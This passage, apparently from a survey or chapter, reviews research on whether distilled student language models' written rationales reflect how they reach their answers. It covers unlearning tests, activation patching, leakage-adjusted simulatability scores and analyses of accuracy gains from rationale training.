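A test that changes a model's weights has a better chance of showing whether its answers and explanations come from a shared computation or from separate ones. Tutek and colleagues make a model unlearn one sentence of its written reasoning at a time, then have it answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes, the information in that sentence was contributing to the answer even when the model didn't write it out.

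The unlearning procedure lowers the probability the model gives to the sentence, while a second loss term keeps its behavior on four sentences from other questions nearly unchanged. Tutek and colleagues applied the loss only to content words such as nouns, verbs and numbers, because otherwise the models tended to lose the ability to write reasoning. They also changed only one set of weight matrices in each layer, the set that earlier work had identified as a store of facts.

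They tested four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table covers the two datasets that also appear in the work on small student models, and gives the percentage of questions on which unlearning at least one sentence changed the direct answer.

| Model | OpenbookQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 44.3 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 68.6 | 71.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 | 48.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 46.2 | 22.2 |

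General damage to the models does not explain these changes. On 20 other questions from the same dataset, the altered models kept between 94.8 and 99.5 percent of their original answers on average, and their accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, changed by at most 0.3 points.

If a student computed its answers and explanations separately, unlearning a sentence under the prefix [rationale] would change only its explanations, and its direct answers would stay the same. The test can therefore give a negative result where the noise and word-importance tests could not. For the carpet student, the test would be to unlearn "Area = length × width" under [rationale] and check whether the student still writes "(11 × 15) − 16" under [label]. Tutek and colleagues tested general-purpose models that reasoned when prompted. Their results show that written reasoning and direct answers can draw on the same stored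 information, but not that a T5 student's two tasks do.

The answer may also change simply because some of the sentences state it outright, and training a model to avoid such a sentence may make it avoid the answer too. In one example from Tutek and colleagues, the sentence stating the model's prediction was one of those whose removal made the original answer less likely. Testing the model on the 20 other questions might not reveal this, because it may come to avoid the answer only on the question whose reasoning it unlearned. Unlearning only the sentences that don't state the answer would give cleaner evidence.

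An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds. They included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* keeps this restriction when it reuses the test. They also chose factual questions, partly because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic, so the carpet problem is a difficult case.

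One could also look directly for separate parts of the network that produce answers and explanations. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) describes a method that freezes a trained network and learns which weights to keep for one task and which to set to zero. A penalty removes every weight the task does not need. Running this once for [label] and once for [rationale] would show how much the two sets of weights overlap. Removing one task's set and testing the remaining weights on the other task would show whether the other task needs that set. Little overlap would be strong evidence for separate parts, but a large overlap would be more ambiguous because both tasks require reading English.

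### Copying internal states between the two tasks

The most direct test would be activation patching, which copies an internal state recorded while the student explains into the student while it answers. Suppose a second carpet question is identical to Jesse's except that the room is 12 feet by 15 feet and its owner already has 20 square feet of carpet. The experimenter runs the second question with [rationale] and records the encoder's vector at some middle layer for a word that both questions contain, such as "floor". They then run Jesse's question with [label], replace the vector for "floor" at that layer with the recorded one, and let the student finish.

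The choice of word matters because copying the vector for "12" would mostly copy the number itself, which would affect any network's answer. The vector for "floor" can affect the answer only through what the student has computed about the rest of the question.

| Answer after the copy | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| (12 × 15) − 16 | Information about the room from the explaining run also works in the answering run |
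| (12 × 15) − 20 | The vector carries the whole of the second question, so the result is not specific to the part that the rationale covers |
| (11 × 15) − 16 | The answering run does not use this vector, or gets the same information from other words |
| No sensible expression | The two runs store information in incompatible forms |

If the student has two halves, it should not produce (12 × 15) − 16, because the answering units are inactive while it explains and the recorded vector contains nothing they could use. The experimenter would repeat the copy at many words and layers, and in the opposite direction. A copy from the second question's own [label] run would show how large an effect to expect, and a copy from an unrelated question would show how large an effect any disturbance has. Measuring the student's confidence at each layer could locate where the answer forms, but only an intervention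 like this one can show whether the explanation draws on the same state.

No one appears to have published this experiment on a two-task student. Several groups have done something similar with general-purpose models, copying states from a run with written reasoning into a run that answers directly. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses the same question in both runs and replaces the state at the end of the direct prompt with the copied one. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended this to 25 tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. On average, 17 percent of the copied states led Llama 3.1 8B to the correct answer, and 28 percent led Qwen 2.5 7B to it.

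A direct run can evidently use some states copied from a reasoning run, but this does not show that it produces such states unaided. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the Llama model answered 85 percent correctly with written steps and 9 percent without. The copied states also come from the later layers and from words the model had already written, so some may contain little more than the answer it was about to give.

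Copying internal states from a different question helps separate the content of the reasoning from general effects. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), using SVAMP problems and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model close in size to the T5 students. They copied the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between words, from the reasoning run into the direct run. Copying one head at a time had no meaningful effect, but copying a selected group together made the direct run behave more like the reasoning run. States from a different problem had a weaker effect in the same direction, and random values had no such effect. Some of the information the heads carry must therefore be common to many problems, such as the fact that a number comes next.

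Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared the internal states behind a model's answers with those behind its explanations. They changed a few words of a question so that its answer changed, then restored the model's original internal states one word and layer at a time. They measured how far each restoration brought back the original answer and how far it brought back the original explanation. They then compared the two patterns of effects using cosine similarity, where 100 percent means that the patterns match exactly. On CoS-E, the score was 13 percent for the basic version of Gemma-2 2B and 39 percent for the chat version of Gemma-2 9B, the highest of the six models. All the explanations came after the answer, so some of the similarity may reflect the answer's presence in the text. Separate computations could also score well if they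 used the same words at the same layers, because restoring a whole state restores the parts used by both.

The study closest to the missing test is by Guo and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints affect its answers. They copied activations between pairs of questions, both while the model answered and while it explained, and checked whether the places that affected one output also affected the other. The correlation was 0.20 before training, 0.53 in a model trained on explanations alone, and 0.89 in a model whose training also kept its answers close to the original ones. The model trained on explanations alone still learned to explain its original behavior reasonably accurately, so a model can learn to explain its behavior even when its explanations are less closely connected to its answers.

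The result was less clear when Guo and colleagues looked at the answer the model would give without the hint. Copying in one direction, but not the other, moved that answer and the explanation together, and the researchers cannot account for the difference.

Their setup also favors sharing more than the two-task format does, because Qwen3-8B reads from left to right and the request for an explanation comes after the question. The model therefore processes the question identically whether or not it is then asked to explain. A two-task student sees its prefix first, so it can process the question differently for each task. The explanations were also about the model's own behavior, whereas the carpet rationale is about rooms. They did not have to come from the model itself, though. Guo and colleagues also used explanations derived from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53 percent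 of examples. The trained model still described its own current behavior better than it described the behavior of either original model. Its accuracy in describing its own behavior was 69 percent, compared with 88 percent when the explanations came from Qwen.

Training can also directly encourage the answer and the rationale to favor the same words. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2024) adds a third term to the loss of Hsieh and colleagues. For each word in the vocabulary, it takes the highest probability the student gives that word anywhere in the answer, does the same for the rationale, and penalizes differences between the two. The carpet student would do well on this term if "11", "×" and "15" were prominent in both outputs. A student with separate halves for answers and rationales could learn to do that too, since the term compares only the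 outputs, not the processing that produces them.

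## Whether explanations predict the model's own answers

Suppose a two-task student gets the pear question under [label] and wrongly answers yes, the pear would sink. Under [rationale], it writes "A pear is less dense than water." The rationale is true and plausible, but a reader would expect the student to have answered no.

Simulatability tests check for mismatches between a student's rationales and its answers. The experimenter collects the answers and rationales in separate runs, then shows an observer each question with and without the rationale. The observer predicts what the student answered, whether or not that answer was correct. The test doesn't alter the text or the network, so it works even for a student that answers without writing a rationale. It cannot show that the reasoning caused the answer, but an explanation based on the same grounds as the answer should help the observer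 predict that answer better than the question alone does.

### Adjusting for easy questions and leaked answers

The simplest score is how often the observer correctly predicts the model's answer when given both the question and the explanation. Hase and colleagues point out that this score can be high even if the explanation is useless, because the observer may guess the answer from the question or find it stated in the explanation. Their leakage-adjusted simulatability score, LAS, corrects for both.

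For a question x and rationale r, let c(x, r) be 1 if the observer predicts the student's answer correctly from both, and 0 if not. Let c(x) and c(r) be the same for the question alone and the rationale alone. The effect of one explanation is

c(x, r) − c(x)

This is 1 if the explanation corrects a wrong prediction, −1 if it spoils a right one, and 0 if it makes no difference. Subtracting c(x) removes the credit for easy questions. To deal with leakage, Hase and colleagues call an explanation leaking if c(r) = 1, and average the effect separately for the two groups:

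LAS₀ = average of c(x, r) − c(x) over the non-leaking explanations

LAS₁ = average of c(x, r) − c(x) over the leaking explanations

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Both groups count equally, however many explanations each contains. Otherwise the leaking explanations, usually the large majority, would dominate the score.

The observer was another T5-Base model, fine-tuned to predict the student's answers instead of the correct ones. The researchers randomly hid either the question or the explanation during training so that one observer could make all three predictions. Without this step, observers relied too much on the explanations and predicted poorly from the question alone, which would have made the explanations look more useful than they were.

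The next table uses invented numbers for 1,000 questions.

| | Leaking | Non-leaking | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct from the question alone | 855 (95%) | 85 (85%) | 940 (94.0%) |
| Correct with the explanation too | 891 (99%) | 50 (50%) | 941 (94.1%) |
| Effect, in points | +4 | −35 | +0.1 |

The explanations seem to make almost no difference to the observer's overall accuracy, which is 94.1 percent. But LAS is (4 − 35) / 2 = −15.5, because the non-leaking explanations greatly reduce accuracy.

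An explanation counts as non-leaking whenever the observer cannot recover the student's answer from it, even if the explanation is vague or points to a different answer. The remark about density, from the student that said the pear would sink, pointed to a different answer. Any explanations that don't match the student's answers will mostly end up in this group, which determines half of the score.

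### How the T5 students scored

Hase and colleagues trained four kinds of T5-Base student on human explanations. They used CommonsenseQA and a tenth of the training data for SNLI, the inference dataset to which e-SNLI adds explanations. Two of the four were MT-Re and MT-Ra. The other two, ST-Re and ST-Ra, were serial designs, in which one model writes explanations and another reads them before answering. In ST-Re, the first model writes one explanation from the question, as in the work of Rajani and colleagues. In ST-Ra, it writes one for each possible answer, and the second model chooses among them.

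The table gives LAS with 95 percent confidence intervals, followed by the observer's raw accuracy. In the human row, the observer predicts the human label from the human explanation.

| Source of explanations | LAS: SNLI | LAS: CommonsenseQA | Raw accuracy: SNLI | Raw accuracy: CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Re | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 93.72 | 81.05 |
| MT-Ra | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 99.97 | 92.31 |
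| ST-Re | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 93.87 | 82.21 |
| ST-Ra | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 99.84 | 88.53 |
| Humans | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 98.36 | 90.11 |

MT-Re matters most here because Hsieh and colleagues later used its two-task design. It scored worst on both datasets, although its raw accuracy on SNLI was almost the same as that of ST-Re, whose LAS was 16 points higher. Its SNLI explanations were about as close to human ones as MT-Ra's, scoring 19.54 against 19.41 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording. MT-Re had learned to produce explanations that resembled human ones, but they were a poor guide to its answers.

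Hase and colleagues attributed the low score to the non-leaking explanations, which tended to mislead the observer. An MT-Ra student writes its answer first, so it can avoid misleading explanations by fitting them to that answer. Its better score therefore doesn't mean that its answers depend more on reasoning.

The mismatches were also fairly rare. Given the explanations, the observer still predicted 93.72 percent of MT-Re's answers on SNLI, so the explanations can have misled it on at most 6.28 percent of the questions. On CommonsenseQA, the limit is 18.95 percent. The answer and explanation were therefore compatible for most questions, but they would also be compatible in a student with separate parts for answering and explaining.

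The size of the effect is also uncertain. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything from different random starting points, MT-Re scored −15.83, −5.55 and −4.66 on SNLI, and −7.07, −5.38 and −3.53 on CommonsenseQA. All six scores are negative, but the main SNLI result (−15.83) is about three times as large as the other two SNLI scores, and the confidence intervals do not reflect this variation between runs.

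They also tried to fix the problem by training the student and observer together, rewarding explanations that helped the observer and penalizing leakage. This raised MT-Re's score on SNLI to −10.08, a statistically significant improvement, but the change on CommonsenseQA, to −6.32, was not significant. Both scores were still negative, meaning the student's explanations misled the observer more than they helped.

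### Explanations that people like

People's ratings of explanations measure which ones readers prefer, not whether the explanations predict the model's answers. Li and colleagues took 100 CommonsenseQA questions that both their 3-billion-parameter T5 student and its teacher, GPT-3, had answered correctly. Three annotators saw each question with the correct answer and the two explanations in random order, and chose the explanation they preferred. The majority preferred T5's explanation in 14 percent of cases and GPT-3's in 42 percent, and the other 44 percent were ties. All three annotators agreed on only 37 percent of the questions, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that both explanations were good.

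This is a good result for a model that small, but it doesn't show how T5 reached its answers. The annotators already knew the answer, so they had nothing to predict. The study also included only correct answers, which left out the most informative cases, where a student gives a wrong answer and might then explain the right one. And the student was an MT-Ra model, the best setting on this dataset, so it could read its answer before explaining it. *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (2025) had 117 people rate the explanations of four distilled students for plausibility, completeness and similar qualities, but again only where the answer was correct.

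Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations from 1 to 5 by how well they supported the model's answer. The ratings did not correlate well with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

### Whether the observer is a fair judge

T5-Base is a small model, and an explanation that confuses it may be clear to a person, so three of the researchers took over the observer's role for 600 examples. Their judgments of whether an explanation leaked the answer correlated with the model's at 0.53, but the correlation for the effect of individual explanations was only 0.29. Of 85 explanations that had misled the T5 observer, 23 also misled the human observer, 56 made no difference and 6 helped.

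This weakens the MT-Re result in particular, because its negative score depends on misled predictions. If people were misled only about a quarter as often, a human version of the score would be much closer to zero. It is unclear whether that ratio applies to MT-Re, since the 600 examples included explanations only from humans and the ST-Ra model. The people also had no practice predicting the model's answers, while the T5 observer had trained on them.

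Changing the observer model also changes the scores. With RoBERTa-Large as the observer, the score for the human explanations for SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09. Hase and colleagues did not retest the multi-task students with this observer.

In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) tested observers by giving them the student's answer as the "explanation", which should produce the largest possible gain. On e-SNLI, a pretrained T5 observer similar to the one Hase and colleagues used gained only 9.1 points, while an observer trained from scratch gained 54.8. The pretrained observer's gain also differed by 33 points between questions the student had answered correctly and incorrectly, compared with 1.9 points for the observer trained from scratch. A likely reason is that a pretrained observer can already work out many correct answers from the question, so the explanation adds little unless the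 student is wrong.

Chan and colleagues also ran a version with five human annotators. To keep the annotators from relying on what they already knew, the researchers shifted every letter in the dataset by one, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The annotators then learned to predict the answers from the coded text. Seeing the student's answer raised their accuracy by 71.6 points, compared with 51.6 points for ordinary text.

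An observer trained from scratch is less likely to reason as the student does, which is a drawback because simulatability assumes some similarity between the two. But the observer can't be an exact copy of the student, since a copy would predict every answer from the question alone. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that an explanation that just repeats the answer gets the top score on their test while revealing very little about the reasoning. LAS reduces this problem by separating out explanations that leak the answer.

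### Students trained on a teacher's rationales

The students in these experiments learned from crowd workers' explanations, which are often poor, and this training hardly changed their accuracy. On SNLI, MT-Re scored 88.44 percent and a T5 trained only on answers scored 88.14 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. If a student learns from a large model's cleaner rationales and answers more accurately as a result, its explanations might also improve.

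Dai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation*, provide the closest available measurement. They trained LLaMA2-7B students on ChatGPT's rationales for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks such as multi-step arithmetic and tracking shuffled objects. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then served as observers. The table shows how many points the rationales added to each observer's accuracy.

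| Student | ChatGPT as observer | GPT-4 as observer |
|---|---|---|
| Two-task (the design of Hsieh and colleagues) | 6.6 | −0.1 |
| MT-CoT | 36.2 | 25.8 |
| Rationale-first | 40.8 | 29.8 |

Dai and colleagues call this measure LAS, as Wang and colleagues do in *SCOTT*, but it is the overall gain in accuracy, calculated without separating explanations that leak the answer from those that do not. The high scores may therefore come largely from rationales whose last step gives away the answer.

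Leakage doesn't explain the two-task student's low score, though. All the students learned from the same teacher's rationales, so its rationales probably make their conclusions about as clear as the other students' do. If those conclusions usually matched the student's own answers, the observers should have gained much more. Their near-zero gain suggests that the rationales often supported a different answer or were too muddled to follow. The two-task student was also less accurate, answering 42.4 percent of held-out questions correctly compared with 54.2 percent for the rationale-first student, so weaker rationales may account for part of the gap. Dai and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these scores and do not separate them by whether the student's answer was right.

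This is still the best evidence, and it agrees with the MT-Re result despite a different model, teacher, observer and tasks. Training on a teacher's explanations instead of human ones does not seem to be enough to make a two-task student's explanations match its answers.

### Predicting answers to other questions

Leakage is a problem only because the observer predicts the same answer that the explanation is about. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) avoids it by having the observer predict the model's answers to related questions, which tests a property the paper calls counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, an observer should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation has predicted its behavior correctly, even though not all birds can fly.

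Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related questions for each explanation on StrategyQA. People then judged which answer the explanation implied and set aside questions where it implied none. An explanation's precision is the share of the remaining predictions that matched the model's answers. In one mismatch, GPT-4 answered that a BLT would be hard to find in Casablanca because pork is uncommon in Morocco, but also that pork belly would not be hard to find there.

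On these yes-or-no questions, explanations written before the answer did not predict the model's behavior clearly better than explanations written afterward. Precision was 81.1 percent when GPT-4 explained first and 83.9 percent when it explained afterward. For GPT-3.5, it was 77.3 and 76.8 percent. As a check, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. Precision had almost no correlation with people's plausibility ratings (0.012), even though the raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.388.

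A high precision can still come from the observer's general knowledge, an objection that *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises against simulatability in general. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation, and divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

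(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In both conditions, the observer sees the model's original answer, so an explanation that only repeats it adds no information. The questions ask, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and each related question changes at most two details of the patient's profile. Across 18 models, explanations produced between 11 and 37 percent of the possible gain. The smallest models were less reliable. For Qwen3-0.6B, 15.1 percent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction, compared with 7.4 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family.

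Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped observers more, even when the other model was stronger. This comparison would work well for two-task students. If one half of a student's network answers and a separate half explains, its explanations should help little more than another student's, except where both halves picked up the same quirks from the training data.

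Other results are less encouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from Qwen3-8B and a far larger Qwen model did not help five observers predict the models' answers on its set of questions. After the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific predictions that were often wrong. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) directly rewarded models for reasoning that let an observer predict their answers to related questions. They chose questions where the observer and the model disagreed about the right answer, so that the observer had to rely on the reasoning. The observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, though it rose by 35 on a separate test of whether the reasoning revealed the influence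 of planted hints.

None of these studies tested a two-task student. For the carpet student, a useful related question would mention the 16 square feet of carpet before the size of the room. An observer who read the rationale "Area = length × width" would expect (11 × 15) − 16. A student that multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the third would instead write (16 × 11) − 15 under [label]. This would show that its answer doesn't follow its rationale, even though it answered the original question correctly.

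## What the accuracy gains are and what could cause them

Training a two-task student on a teacher's explanations usually makes its answers more accurate, even though its own explanations can be a poor guide to those answers. These gains are the usual evidence that small models learn to reason from a teacher's explanations.

### The gains in T5 students

Hsieh and colleagues trained T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters, on human-labeled answers with and without rationales. Most of the rationales came from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They also tried rationales from GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion, and for comparison trained a student that gives its rationale before its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over four runs.

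| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Two-task, PaLM rationales | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |
| Two-task, GPT-NeoX rationales | 89.12 | 48.15 | 63.25 | 63.00 |
| Rationale-first, PaLM rationales | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Number of test questions | 9,824 | 1,000 | 1,221 | 200 |

With PaLM's rationales, the two-task student gained 6 points on ANLI and between 1.1 and 2.9 points on the other datasets. The rationale-first student did worse than the two-task student on every dataset, and slightly worse than the answer-only student on ANLI and CommonsenseQA. This is some evidence against the idea that rationales help because the student reasons with them, since the student that could read its own rationale before answering gained less than the one that could not. A small model may write a bad rationale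 and then follow it. The answer also makes up only a few of the words in a rationale-first target, so it contributes little to the loss.

Rationales also reduced the number of training examples the student needed. With an eighth of the e-SNLI training set, the two-task student beat an answer-only student trained on all of it. It needed 75 percent fewer examples on ANLI, 25 percent fewer on CommonsenseQA and 20 percent fewer on SVAMP.

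The paper's best-known result is that a T5 with 770 million parameters beat PaLM on ANLI after fine-tuning on 80 percent of the training set. Much of that advantage is the ordinary benefit of fine-tuning, since PaLM had seen only about ten worked examples. But the rationales also contributed, because a T5 of the same size trained only on answers did not match PaLM even with the whole training set.

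Li, Chen and colleagues also used T5-Base, with rationales from GPT-3. They combined three ways of producing rationales with the three multi-task forms, and all nine combinations beat answer-only training on all three of their datasets. The next table shows the results for each form, averaged over the three kinds of rationale.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
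| Answers only | 63.05 | 58.60 | 58.08 |
| MT-Re | 63.87 | 60.35 | 59.65 |
| MT-Ra | 64.23 | 60.64 | 59.53 |
| MT-CoT | 63.77 | 60.70 | 60.32 |
| Best single combination | 64.50 | 61.05 | 60.68 |

The best combinations gained 1.45, 2.45 and 2.60 points. The choice of form changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points on any dataset. MT-CoT came last of the three forms on CommonsenseQA, was level with MT-Ra on StrategyQA and led on OpenbookQA. It is the only form in which an answer follows a rationale, so it should have a clear lead if students improved by learning to derive answers from rationales.

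The gains were larger when training data was scarce. With 50 CommonsenseQA examples, rationales raised accuracy from 21.92 to 29.25 percent, where guessing would score 20. With 400 examples, the gain was only 2 points. The best value of α, the weight on the answer loss, rose from 0.1 to 0.6 over the same range, so the student did best with a heavy weight on rationales when it had few examples. OpenbookQA followed this pattern less closely, since its largest gain, 5.9 points, came with 400 examples.

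### How many questions this is

A gain of 1.45 points on the 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions is about 18 more correct answers. The StrategyQA gain is about 6 more correct answers out of 229, and the OpenbookQA gain is 13 more out of 500. On SVAMP, Hsieh and colleagues' two-task student answered about 6 more questions correctly out of 200.

Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the gains that Li, Chen and colleagues found. On CommonsenseQA, scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.50 for the answer-only student and 0.22 for the best combination. The difference between their averages over five runs each was 1.45 points, about six times its standard error. New runs would therefore probably give a similar result, but only on the same questions. A different set of 1,221 questions could move a single student's score by a point or more, though the difference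 between the students would vary less because both answer the same questions.

Tuning α may have inflated the measured gain. Li, Chen and colleagues tried nine values and chose among them using the development sets, which are questions set aside for such decisions. The official test answers for CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA are not public, so the researchers also reported accuracy on the development sets. They describe no further split, so they apparently used the same questions to choose α and to measure the gain. The answer-only student has no α to tune, so it had only one attempt at a high score, while the other students had nine.

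The gains are small but probably real. If all nine values were equally good, and the researchers picked the best of nine five-run averages that varied as much as the answer-only student's did, a rough calculation suggests that luck alone would add about 0.3 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.9 on StrategyQA. That is less than a quarter of the best CommonsenseQA gain and over a third of the best StrategyQA gain. OpenbookQA has a separate test set, and the best gain there was the largest of the three. Hsieh and colleagues also used separate validation questions for CommonsenseQA and still found a gain of 1.10 points on the same 1,221 questions.

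### From higher accuracy to reasoning

To conclude from these results that the student learned to reason, one has to accept four claims:

1. The student became more accurate.
2. The rationales caused the improvement.
3. They did so through the reasoning they contain.
4. The student carries out that reasoning when it answers a new question.

The T5 results support the claim that accuracy improved, and give fairly good support to the claim that rationales were the cause, because the students being compared had the same questions and correct answers, and Li, Chen and colleagues kept every training setting except α the same. Adding an explanation task does not seem to be enough by itself, since human explanations hardly changed accuracy in Hase and colleagues' experiments. Something about the teacher's rationales therefore probably matters.

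But accuracy can't show what the student learned from the explanations. A student that trains on sentences like the one about blotters absorbing liquids may learn how to get from a requirement to an object that meets it. Or it may only learn a fact about blotters, or a stronger association between "ink" and "blotter". Any of these would help it answer similar questions.

Even if the reasoning in the rationales helped during training, the student might not repeat it later. Rationales about carpets could help a student learn that "feet long" and "feet wide" go together, and it could then write a multiplication sign whenever it sees them. Similarly, people who learn multiplication by repeated addition can later recall that seven eights are 56 without adding. The student's accuracy would rise because of the reasoning it had been shown, even though it would be using a learned pattern to answer.

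### Other causes of the same gains

Several other mechanisms could raise accuracy, alone or together, and they make different predictions.

| Possible cause | How it would raise accuracy | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The student learns a procedure and applies it to new questions | Correct steps in a sensible order help more than the same words jumbled |
| Added facts | The rationales contain facts the student lacks | A plain list of the facts helps as much, and questions that need other facts gain little |
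| Richer signal about the answer | A label is a word or two, while a rationale has many words connected with the right answer | Keywords from the rationale help as much as full sentences |
| Regularization | A second task keeps the student from memorizing quirks of the training questions | The gain is largest when data is scarce, and an unrelated writing task also helps |
| More training | The student trains on more text | An answer-only student catches up if it trains for longer |
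| Tuning of α | Researchers try several weights and report the best | The gain shrinks on questions that played no part in the choice |

The large gains with 50 examples fit most of these causes. A student trained on so few examples lacks facts and procedures, gets little feedback from the labels and memorizes easily, so almost any extra information should help it.

The comparison between teachers is more informative. On CommonsenseQA, training on GPT-NeoX's rationales raised accuracy by 1.06 points, and training on PaLM's raised it by 1.10, although PaLM is 27 times larger and presumably reasons better. This suggests that the quality of the reasoning mattered little there, which is consistent with the gain coming from simple facts or from words related to the answer. On SVAMP, where a rationale has to get the arithmetic right, GPT-NeoX's rationales raised accuracy by only 0.37 points, compared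 with 2.87 for PaLM's. This difference is consistent with the steps themselves mattering in arithmetic, but it is weak evidence because there were only 200 test questions.

Regularization could plausibly explain the gains on the smaller datasets. Hsieh and colleagues trained T5-Base for up to 10,000 steps, with 64 examples per step. At that limit, the model would pass through the ANLI training set about 38 times, CommonsenseQA 73 times and SVAMP nearly 900 times, so an answer-only student had plenty of opportunity to memorize. Regularization explains the e-SNLI gain poorly, because the student would see each of the 549,367 training examples only about once, yet accuracy rose by 1.13 points, or about 111 questions.

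The step limit also makes it unlikely that the two-task student got more parameter updates. But it did train on more text, because each question came with a rationale as well as an answer. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) uses one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to write training examples for the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off, so differences between teachers can't affect the comparison. The examples with reasoning still contain more text, however.

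The number of rationales can matter a great deal. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) compared students of 11 teachers and found a rank correlation of 0.92 between a student's score and the number of rationales in its training data. The teachers also differed in other ways, so the number of rationales may not be the whole cause.

To tell which of these causes is responsible, researchers need experiments that alter the rationales, for example by shuffling their words or making their reasoning wrong. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks cannot distinguish between the causes.

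### Students that write the steps first

The strongest evidence for real learning comes from student models that write out their reasoning before they answer, especially in arithmetic. Magister and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 XXL on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model got 8.11 percent right when trained on answers alone and 21.99 percent when trained to write PaLM's steps first, even though the latter training used fewer problems (5,337 instead of 6,725) because the researchers removed those PaLM got wrong. On MAWPS, another set of word problems, accuracy rose from 54.15 to 70.41 percent.

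Extra facts or better word associations are unlikely to produce gains of this size, since the numbers differ from problem to problem. Writing steps clearly helps here, because an answer-only student has to do the whole calculation before writing its first word, while a student that writes "2 cans of 3 tennis balls each is 6" can use the 6 in the next step. In SVAMP, the student only has to write an expression, not calculate its value, which may partly explain why writing rationales first helped so little in the experiments of Hsieh and colleagues.

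Magister and colleagues also ran the student's equations through a calculator, which corrected each result and carried it into later steps, and accuracy on GSM8K rose to 38.21 percent. A calculator can fix "5 + 5 = 11" but cannot choose which numbers to add, so the student must often have chosen suitable operations and then miscalculated. This is good evidence that it learned something about how to solve the problems.

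The results outside arithmetic are less favorable. Magister and colleagues write that training on reasoning raised StrategyQA accuracy from 68.12 to 71.98 percent, but their results table lists the higher score under human-written reasoning. Training on PaLM's reasoning lowered accuracy to 67.15 percent, and training on GPT-3's lowered it to 63.77. The researchers also trained students to track a coin through two flips and tested them on longer sequences. Writing the steps raised accuracy on three flips from 13.10 to 86.70 percent but lowered it on four flips from 73.80 to 70.50. A properly learned procedure should not depend so much on the number of flips.

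In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Li, Hessel and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on GPT-3's rationales. QuaRel, one of their datasets, has two-choice questions about physical relationships, such as whether a carpet is rougher than an ice rink.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | QuaRel | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 63.0 | 59.0 | 60.2 |
| One rationale per question | 68.2 | 71.2 | 50.0 |
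| Up to 30 rationales per question | 67.0 | 83.8 | 67.0 |

Training on one rationale per question was enough on CommonsenseQA but made the student 10 points worse on OpenbookQA. Li, Hessel and colleagues also compared ways of choosing five rationales per question, such as taking the most varied or those the teacher found most probable. A random choice often did about as well, and every selection did much worse than the full set. They concluded that the number of rationales was a key factor. Many different rationales for one question may help a student pick out the reasoning they share, but they also provide much more training text.

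Li, Hessel and colleagues' strongest evidence for better reasoning comes from film reviews, which the students had to classify as positive or negative. On the ordinary test set, the student trained with rationales was slightly less accurate than the student trained only on answers, at 95.5 percent compared with 96.1. On a contrast set, where people had made small edits that usually reversed a review's verdict, it scored 92.0 percent and the answer-only student scored 81.6. The rationales seem to have made the student less reliant on surface patterns that such edits break. The researchers nevertheless warn that a correct answer may not result from the process its rationale describes. They saw many promising rationales that gave a wrong answer in the last few words.

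### Student size and the length of the reasoning

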